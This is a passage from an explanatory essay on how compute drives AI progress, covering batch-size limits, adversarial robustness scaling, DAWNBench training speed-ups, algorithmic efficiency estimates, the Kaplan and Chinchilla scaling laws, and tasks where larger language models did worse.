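Training ViT-22B on a single processor core would have taken about 82 years at the speed Djolonga and colleagues report. Large runs need many processors, and the simplest way to use them is to divide each batch of pictures among them. Each processor calculates how the parameters should change for its own pictures, and the system averages the results and updates the network once. Twice as many processors can handle a batch twice as large in about the same time.

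This saves time only if larger batches reduce the number of steps. A bound that Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, quote from optimisation theory suggests when they do. For certain simple problems, the distance from the best solution after T steps with batches of size b is at most on the order of

H/T² + L/√(T·b)

where H and L depend on the problem. The second term comes from the randomness of small batches. While it dominates, doubling b allows half as many steps. Once b is large, the first term dominates, and only more steps can reduce it. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the bound, so the team tested the relationship by experiment.

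For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), researchers trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm, and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error. They searched for the best training settings at each batch size, because settings that suit small batches can make large ones look worse than they are. In every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less than half, and finally did not reduce it at all. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) found the same three phases in networks with most of their connections removed.

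The limit on useful batch size varied widely. Shallue and Dahl's (2019) summary of the work, *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*, reports that a small network on CIFAR-10 gained nothing from batches larger than 1,024, while ResNet-50 on ImageNet still gained at 65,536. At that size, one pass through ImageNet's training set takes about 20 steps. Beyond the limit, doubling the batch doubles the compute and saves no time.

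The limit on batch size was hard to predict from the problem. One text collection was 1,000 times larger than another but did not support larger batches. The network and the training algorithm usually mattered more than the data, and adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, raised the limit considerably. This supports OpenAI's explanation that methods able to use more chips made larger runs worthwhile. Developers can also split the network itself among processors, as Djolonga and colleagues did in addition to dividing the batches.

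### Pictures altered to fool the classifier

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is close to 100 percent, but by early 2024 the best accuracy under this attack was about 71 percent.

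In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether more compute would close the gap. The standard defence attacks each training picture before the network learns from it, so a training step takes about nine times as much compute. Since CIFAR-10 has so few pictures, they used image generators to produce up to hundreds of millions more. They then fitted the formula with N and D, adding terms for the quality of the generated pictures.

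With good pictures, the best model size and number of pictures grew at about the same rate. The previous record-holder was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about a point with the same training compute. The team's best network reached 73.71 percent accuracy on much smaller pictures than AlexNet used. It took more than 10^21 FLOP to train, about 2,000 times as much as AlexNet.

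They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent, about what they estimated for people. Even with unlimited perfect training pictures, reaching that level would take about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. That is also about a billion times what their best network used, or 30 doublings of compute to gain 16 percentage points. The forecast could be badly wrong because it extends so far beyond their measurements, and a better training method could change it. But accuracy was already rising slowly with compute in the range they measured.

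The ceiling near 90 percent seems to come from the test. Three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network. They could not reliably recognise 727 of them, some of which now seemed to show a different object. Removing those pictures raises the network's score to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people from 90.5 to 96.5 percent, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human figures are rough because they assume that people would classify all the other pictures correctly.

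These results don't fit well with a simple version of the predictive claim. Compute can supply new training pictures for this task, a program can score the answers, and scores have plenty of headroom, but adding compute improves them only a little. Headroom limits how much a system can gain on a test, but it doesn't determine how much compute each gain takes.

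## Reaching the same accuracy with less compute

A developer can also fix a target accuracy and look for the least compute that reaches it. DAWNBench, a contest that Stanford University opened in October 2017, set such a target for image classifiers. Entrants had to reach 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or as cheaply as possible. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions, which is an easier standard than the single-prediction accuracies in the previous section. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, could already meet it.

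The baseline entry took 10 days on eight K80 GPUs and cost $1,112. Fast.ai, Jeremy Howard's small non-profit lab, entered with some of its students ten days before the deadline. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes their entry, which ran on one rented machine with eight newer V100 GPUs. Google won the overall speed category with a run of about half an hour on its own chips.

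That August, three people from fast.ai and a US defence agency rented 16 such machines, with 128 GPUs between them, and reached 93 percent in 18 minutes. Google's entry had also used 128 processors. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) puts the cost of the run at about $40.

### How fast.ai trained so quickly

Progressive resizing starts training on small pictures and switches to larger ones later. The arithmetic in a convolutional network grows with the number of pixels, so a 128 by 128 picture takes about a third as much arithmetic as the usual 224 by 224. Small pictures are enough for learning roughly what cats and dogs look like, but telling dog breeds apart may take more detail. Fast.ai finished training with 288 by 288 pictures, which made the network more accurate.

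The team also used half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. V100 GPUs have special circuits that do half-precision arithmetic much faster, though the number of operations stays the same. However, 16-bit numbers are less exact and cover a narrower range, so very small updates can round to zero. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, had published a working example, and fast.ai built the method into its software library.

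Another technique concerned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. A high rate can save many steps but may make training break down at the start. To prevent this, warm-up begins with a low rate and raises it gradually. Leslie Smith of the Naval Research Laboratory had found that raising the rate very slowly while reducing momentum could make training five to ten times as fast. This helped fast.ai reach the contest's required 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in under three minutes, compared with over an hour for the previous leader. On ImageNet, very high rates kept the network from reaching 93 percent, and the team turned to progressive resizing.

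Most programs cut a square from the middle of each photograph before classifying it. Howard's team had the network classify the whole photograph instead, and it reached the target accuracy 23 percent faster.

### Hardware and software gains

The fastest run was 800 times as fast as the baseline. Results from between the two help to divide up this gain.

| Main change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
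|---|---|---|---|
| Eight V100 GPUs instead of eight K80s | 10 days | 15 hours | 16 times |
| Half precision and better methods on eight V100s | 15 hours | 3 hours | 5 times |
| 128 V100s instead of eight | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 10 times |

This division is rough, because the entries in the top row may also have differed in software, and the final run included new efficiency improvements such as the rectangular pictures. Still, most of the speed-up came from using more chips and newer ones.

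Using more chips also took more total GPU time. The three-hour run used 24 GPU-hours, and the 18-minute run used 38 despite its better methods. Howard says Tencent had trained on ImageNet in under seven minutes with 2,048 GPUs, or up to 240 GPU-hours. The runs may have used different GPUs, but the pattern fits the limits on splitting up a batch that Shallue and colleagues measured.

### Howard's case against big compute

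Howard wrote that he had heard for 25 years that big results need big compute, and he said this had never been true. He listed ideas people had developed without large machines, including dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training), the Adam training algorithm, and the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. He worried that easy access to huge resources was making his friends at Google and OpenAI less creative, and that researchers without them were giving up on important problems. He thought a good experimenter with a slow computer should always be able to overtake a bad one with a fast computer.

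The contest supports the narrower conclusion that a small team can reduce the compute needed for a known result. It doesn't show that the team could have produced a new result with as little compute. Entrants knew that 93 percent accuracy was possible and which networks could reach it, so they could concentrate on using less compute. OpenAI later suggested that in some research, reaching a new capability typically takes a lot of compute, and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. Fast.ai's success was a refinement of this kind. Howard's list of ideas is better evidence for his view, though an idea that takes little compute to develop may still need a large run before it produces a big result.

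### Would researchers waste compute if it were scarce?

The December 2018 forum essay *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth* used the contest to argue that researchers short of compute would work harder to save it. The main techniques behind fast.ai's results were known but were not the default in the standard software libraries. Even a Google team promoting its own chips lacked some of these techniques at first.

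Software changes can also reduce the memory needed for training. Google's language model BERT needed chips with 64 gigabytes of memory to train properly, until someone rewrote the program with three memory-saving techniques to fit on an ordinary GPU.

The commenter who thought compute was plentiful only for small problems considered ImageNet one of these, because it took about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo.

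Another commenter asked how much of the fivefold speed-up on eight V100s was due to lower precision. The author checked and found that the 15-hour run had used 32-bit numbers. The commenter thought the switch to 16 bits should by itself make a V100 more than five times as fast, which would account for the whole speed-up without the other methods. The author agreed that the result was now less impressive, but still counted it partly as a software gain, since programmers had to work to make 16-bit training succeed.

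The author also had a cleaner comparison, because training on a single Google TPU chip had used 16-bit numbers from the start. Training time on that chip had fallen from 12 hours 30 minutes to 2 hours 44 minutes, a speedup of about 4.6 times. It first dropped to about six hours, with changes to the network's normalisation, the training labels and the way the program loaded pictures. It halved again after Google adopted fast.ai's progressive resizing and learning-rate schedule. The commenter suspected that the earlier drop came mostly from fixing code poorly adapted to new hardware, and that only the last halving resembled steady progress. The author did not expect researchers to keep finding twofold savings at that pace either.

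The price of compute is a stronger objection to the author's argument. A commenter had a problem that needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. He could have spent perhaps six months reducing that to 32, but instead paid a few thousand dollars for a machine with 128. He still valued compute, but his time was worth more. The same calculation applies to the rectangular pictures. If they save 23 percent of a $40 run, or about $9, and cost $4,000 of an engineer's time, they pay for themselves only after more than 400 runs. On a single $10 million run, they would save $2.3 million. Researchers who ignore the saving on small runs may therefore be sensible, and a better test of the argument is whether developers ignore it on very expensive ones. The author conceded that a few well-funded teams might already have solved these problems internally.

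### Forty-four times less compute for AlexNet's accuracy

Improvements in DAWNBench's times and prices came from better methods, but also from better chips, cheaper rental and more efficient use of each chip. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) isolated the effect of better methods by counting operations. Algorithmic efficiency here is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed result. The fixed result they chose was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1 percent with five guesses per image.

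They trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, using much the same method as OpenAI had for its chart. The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record and shows how much of each saving came from the number of passes through the training images and how much from the number of operations per pass.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving |
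|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

To reach the same accuracy, GoogLeNet needed more operations per pass through the training data than AlexNet but far fewer passes. EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over that period.

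Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including shortcut connections between layers, sparser connections, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. EfficientNet also relied on architecture search, and it improved on ShuffleNet by a factor of 1.8. Hernandez and Brown offer this explanation cautiously because they had not tested each change separately.

The factor of 44 depends on details of the measurement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Under the initial learning-rate schedule, many networks matched AlexNet only after 31 passes, just after a sudden drop in the learning rate. A smoother schedule often made the measured efficiency two to four times higher, with little effect on final accuracy.

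The compute needed to reach ResNet-50's accuracy fell tenfold in four years, a similar rate. The dollar cost of the best DAWNBench entry for the same accuracy fell by a factor of 184 in about a year, from $2,323. That starting figure is about twice the one in the forum essay. Prices and hardware can evidently change the cost of training much faster than methods do.

Savings in other fields came sooner. The Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a translation system from three years earlier, and AlphaZero needed eight times less than AlphaGo Zero. Hernandez and Brown note that all their examples come from tasks that attracted heavy investment and where researchers agree there was great progress. OpenAI's chart of large training runs has the same selection effect. The rates may therefore not hold for tasks that received little investment or where progress has been slow.

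They also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute from that chart by the 25-fold saving up to 2018, and estimated that the largest projects in 2018 had 7.5 million times as much "effective compute" as those in 2012. They call this estimate speculative. It assumes that a saving measured on a small image classifier also applies to the largest systems, and that better methods and more compute contribute independently.

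### Savings that grow with scale

Researchers have since questioned whether the gains from better methods are independent of the amount of compute used. If the best methods save more compute in larger models, part of the apparent progress in methods would depend on growth in compute.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, distinguishes compute-independent improvements, which already help small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the model is large. One of its compute-dependent examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. This reduction hardly mattered for the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019, but it became important as models grew.

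Josephson's team at the University of Chicago combined three compute-independent improvements in a language model with 165 million parameters. Together, these cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson puts the gain from the Transformer design at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes. However, the team did not test the improvements at several sizes. It classified them partly by whether earlier papers used them in small models, which is weak evidence about how the gains grow.

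DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, shows how much compute better methods can save on a very large training run. US export controls limited its developers' access to the best chips. According to Josephson, the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. He attributes the savings to a more compact form of attention, lower-precision arithmetic, and a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token.

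Both sides can use this example. DeepSeek achieved strong results with about a tenth of the GPU time, which supports Howard. But the run would have taken a single GPU more than 300 years, and Josephson thinks the methods that helped most work best at that scale. The GPU time also excludes any experiments before the final run. The example fits the price argument, because DeepSeek had an expensive run and too few chips, so savings that academics could ignore were worth a great deal to it.

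*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the dependence on scale more directly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the changes responsible.

They trained small Transformers with and without several improvements made since 2017. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. Even after they included estimates from other papers for data and for methods they had not tested, the total saving for small models stayed below 100-fold.

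They then compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute. Suppose the reducible error of the older method is a₁·C^(−b₁) and that of the newer one a₂·C^(−b₂). If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the newer method saves the same factor at every scale. If b₂ is larger, the saving is proportional to

C^(b₂/b₁ − 1)

where C is the compute used by the newer method. With made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.25, so a model trained with 10,000 times the compute has a saving ten times larger.

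The Transformer's scaling curve was steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 barely changed the slope of its curve. The difference between the Transformer and the LSTM is some evidence against Forethought's view that better methods only shift the scaling curve, although most of the methods tested did only shift it.

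Extending the curves to the compute used in 2023 implies a total reduction in compute by a factor of about 3,360. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and data for 3.7, and the remaining changes for 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, so that equal factors count equally.

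This reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the team extended the curves. A small error in an exponent causes a large error in the result over that range. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain if the difference in exponents was 25 percent larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that better training settings might have improved the LSTM, which few researchers have tried to scale.

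Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain. Better data may account for part of the difference. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress may come from data, including text that other models have written. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Such savings depend on the compute already used to train the larger model, which the calculation leaves out.

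### Conflicting rates

Recent estimates of how quickly methods improve differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k·log(compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at several sizes, and obtained an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

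Because k is in the exponent, small changes in k change the estimated rate a lot. The Llama 2 models gave k = 0.20 and a rate of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave k = 0.12 and about 20 times a year. The full range of rates was 1 to 50 times a year. When compute seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods, so the rate is no more certain than the return to compute. The formula also assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption, and it conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

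Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, got higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score level, Scher found the least training compute any model had used to reach that score so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

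Scher measured how fast developers catch up to a result that someone else has already achieved. This can be easier than achieving it first, because later developers know the result is possible and can distil existing models. He also had little data, and his estimates of the yearly reduction in compute for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the benchmark study with Ho, objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute accounted for the result. He withdrew that objection after Scher removed the two models and the figures became 16 and 44. He still considered the method unreliable, because later models may score higher due to training aimed at the tests, and because reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which isn't counted as training compute. But he agreed that the usual older estimate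 of 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language-model training, 2012–2023, at the compute of leading models | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined test scores of leading models | 6 times (range 1–50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10 times (2–50) |
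| Scher | Catch-up on test scores, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times, depending on the average |

Scher's own forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Catch-up rates like his are useful for predicting when a small company can copy today's best model, but they are a poor guide to how much better the best model would become if its developer's compute stopped growing.

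Even a single set of results can give very different rates of efficiency improvement, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The series introduces no new algorithms, so all of the apparent improvement comes from compute.

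### Compute for experiments

Better methods may also depend on compute because researchers need experiments to find them. This matters for the question of whether AI systems that automate research could speed up progress without more chips. Economists often model two inputs that only partly replace each other with a formula of this kind:

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K the compute for experiments and L the amount of research work, all set to 1 at present. If ρ is negative, compute becomes a bottleneck, and even unlimited research work could raise Y only to 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, a value close to estimates for American manufacturing, progress could become at most 5.7 times as fast. For ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and for ρ = 0 there is no limit.

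Critics doubt that a figure from manufacturing for how well one input can replace another applies to AI research. Since AlexNet, compute for experiments has grown perhaps 100-million-fold, while the amount of research work has grown only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and research work were as hard to substitute as that figure implies, extra compute should be nearly useless by now, but AI companies still spend heavily on both.

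Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that the number of large experiments matters more than the total compute. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. If a company's total compute and largest run both grow a hundredfold, it can run no more useful experiments than before.

The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 GPUs, far more than most independent researchers can get.

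Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the LSTM and the Transformer supports Davidson, since the difference in slope was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But they knew in advance which design had won, and a method that does worse than its rivals at small scale would be easier to miss. The other scale-dependent change they identified, the better division of compute between model size and data, supports Josephson. Researchers had first chosen a poor division partly because they had derived it from models that were too small.

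## Pretraining language models

Unlike most of the large image collections, text needs no labels. During pretraining, a language model is given part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that the writer used more likely. Almost every token in a document can serve as the right answer for the tokens before it, so 20 billion tokens provide about 20 billion training examples.

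The text is also used to score the model. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 5 percent gives 3.0. The average loss on text the model has never seen measures how well it predicts, without anyone grading its answers. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on scaling, thinks the approach worked because text is versatile. People can put almost any problem into words, so this one score reflects skills in a wide range of subjects.

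### The power laws of 2020

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, and the amount ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When only one resource was scarce, the loss L followed one of three formulas:

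L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days, used as efficiently as possible. The last formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop/s-day and 2.37 for ten. The network's design mattered much less than its size. A network with six wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

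In these formulas, the loss keeps falling toward zero as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but they expected it eventually because no model can predict text perfectly.

They also found that, as the compute budget C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to conflict with the exponents for loss, since loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. Its explanation is that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

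The equations also implied that they would eventually fail. To avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training text at the expense of new text, a growing model needed the amount of text to grow as about C^0.54, twice the exponent in the recommended split. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss would fall below the lowest loss the text could support. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws had to fail by then, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days by Ord's figures and was clearly better than GPT-3, so the speculation was too pessimistic.

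### How Chinchilla changed the split

Two years later a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
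2. They fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes with each, and found the size at the bottom of each curve.
3. They fitted the formula with separate terms for model size and data to all the final losses.

All three methods suggested that model size and the amount of training text should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

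Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run to last about 130 billion tokens and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. At that stage the learning rate was still too high for the model to settle, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

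The third method gave

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

but the fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for the largest models. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

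Training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6,700 petaflop/s-days. The table applies the corrected formula to three ways of dividing roughly that budget. The first row uses Kaplan and colleagues' constants and their assumption that a practical run takes twice the minimum compute.

| Split | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Predicted loss |
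|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 485 billion | 180 billion | 0.042 | 0.159 | 2.018 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. The formula implies that a run that divided its compute well between model size and text could match Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute, and the loss in the first row with a little over a quarter.

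Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics. The team also switched to a better version of the Adam training algorithm, which may explain some of the gain.

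A smaller model also takes less compute every time someone uses it. If DeepMind had halved Chinchilla's size again and doubled its text, the predicted loss would have risen by only 0.005 nats, and each answer would have taken half the compute. A company that expects many users therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule suggests.

### Ord's scaling paradox

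Ord objects that the loss falls very little as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In one of OpenAI's charts, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days. The line looks steep because the vertical axis covers much less than a factor of ten, while the horizontal axis covers many factors of ten. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. Ord calls it a paradox that such poor returns produced such impressive systems.

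He thinks Hoffmann and colleagues' results are even worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but any curve bends this way as it approaches a floor. In the corrected formula, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178) when the developer divides compute well, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 88 times in the faulty fit. The factor of a million comes from measuring the distance to a loss of zero, which no model could reach. Measuring from the floor makes the diminishing returns look less extreme, but it depends on knowing where the floor is, and two fits to results from the same experiments put it at 1.69 and 1.82.

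The loss is also logarithmic, so improvements can look smaller than they are. When it falls from 6 nats to 3, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

Another reply accepts that the reductions in loss are small but argues that they can bring useful new abilities. Kaplan and colleagues made this point, comparing the loss to economic growth, whose smooth curve doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Ord agrees with much of this. In a May 2025 interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he said that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 law, each step should have cut the loss by about 19 percent, yet users felt a large improvement both times.

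Chinchilla had a 3.5 percent lower loss than Gopher on web pages from a public text collection, and gave 19 percent fewer wrong answers on MMLU. So a small fall in loss can accompany a much larger fall in errors on a test that people care about. However, the difference in loss did not predict which subjects would improve, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in college mathematics.

Test scores also have diminishing returns. According to CSET's report *Scaling AI*, raising the computing budget for models that write computer programs from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed from about 65 to 75 percent. CSET projected about 80 percent for a billion-dollar model and only 90 percent for a trillion-dollar one. In these projections, each tenfold increase beyond $100 million removes about a fifth of the remaining failures.

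Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures because people had found inventive ways to use existing models. The projection was therefore too low as a forecast of what people would achieve, even if it correctly described the return to larger training budgets. Inventive use can also take extra compute, such as when someone has a model write many programs and tests them all. CSET also noticed that people who download public models often prefer medium-sized ones, even when larger and more powerful ones are free.

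### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Predicting human writing is different from most tasks people give a language model, and a model can get better at prediction while getting worse at those tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks where this happens. The organizers tested entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including some models that contestants could not use. Of 99 entries, 11 won a $5,000 prize, and none qualified for the larger prizes. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time.

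McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "Fonder" |
| The model imitates human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | No |
| The task resembles an easier one | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Dog |
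| Examples in the prompt mislead | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which the good bets also won | Judging by who won |

The pet question shows why a falling score should be interpreted carefully. Small models got nearly all such questions right and large ones got nearly all wrong, but the correct answer was always "Yes", so a small model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100 percent without understanding any of the questions.

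The beagle question suggests that the decline could reverse. A small model answers at random. A larger one has learned that a beagle is a dog but ignores the word "not", so it does worse than chance. An even larger one might take the word into account.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found such reversals in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest models in the contest. As model size increased, results got worse and then better on six of the 11 tasks, improved steadily on one, and kept getting worse on four. With one solved example in the prompt, none of those four still showed a steady decline. On several tasks, though, the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

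The contest organisers later received GPT-4's results on five of the tasks. It answered the pet questions almost perfectly but did worse than chance on the altered quotations. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models that could reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all scored above 98 percent on the pet questions, and most models were nearly perfect on the bets. On the altered quotations, longer reasoning helped the OpenAI models, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These later systems could do most of the tasks, but the study does not show that size was the reason, because it varied the length of the reasoning and not the size of the model.

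Inverse scaling still occurs in some cases. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. Hakim blames long-winded answers, since telling the large models to be brief raised their accuracy on these problems by 26 points. But he had picked the problems because large models did badly on them, so some recovery was likely with any change of prompt.

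*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles both pictures and text had beaten a larger one. When both models worked step by step, the smaller model's typical advantage disappeared, though it kept a clear advantage in 96 cases. Many of the larger models also differed from the smaller ones in design and training.

The contest's entrants were looking for tasks on which scale hurts performance, so its selection effect is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's chart of large training runs. The results prove that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Many of the failures went away with larger models or better prompts, so a decline over a limited range of sizes is a poor predictor of how the next model will perform.

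### GPT-4.5 and the move away from larger pretraining runs

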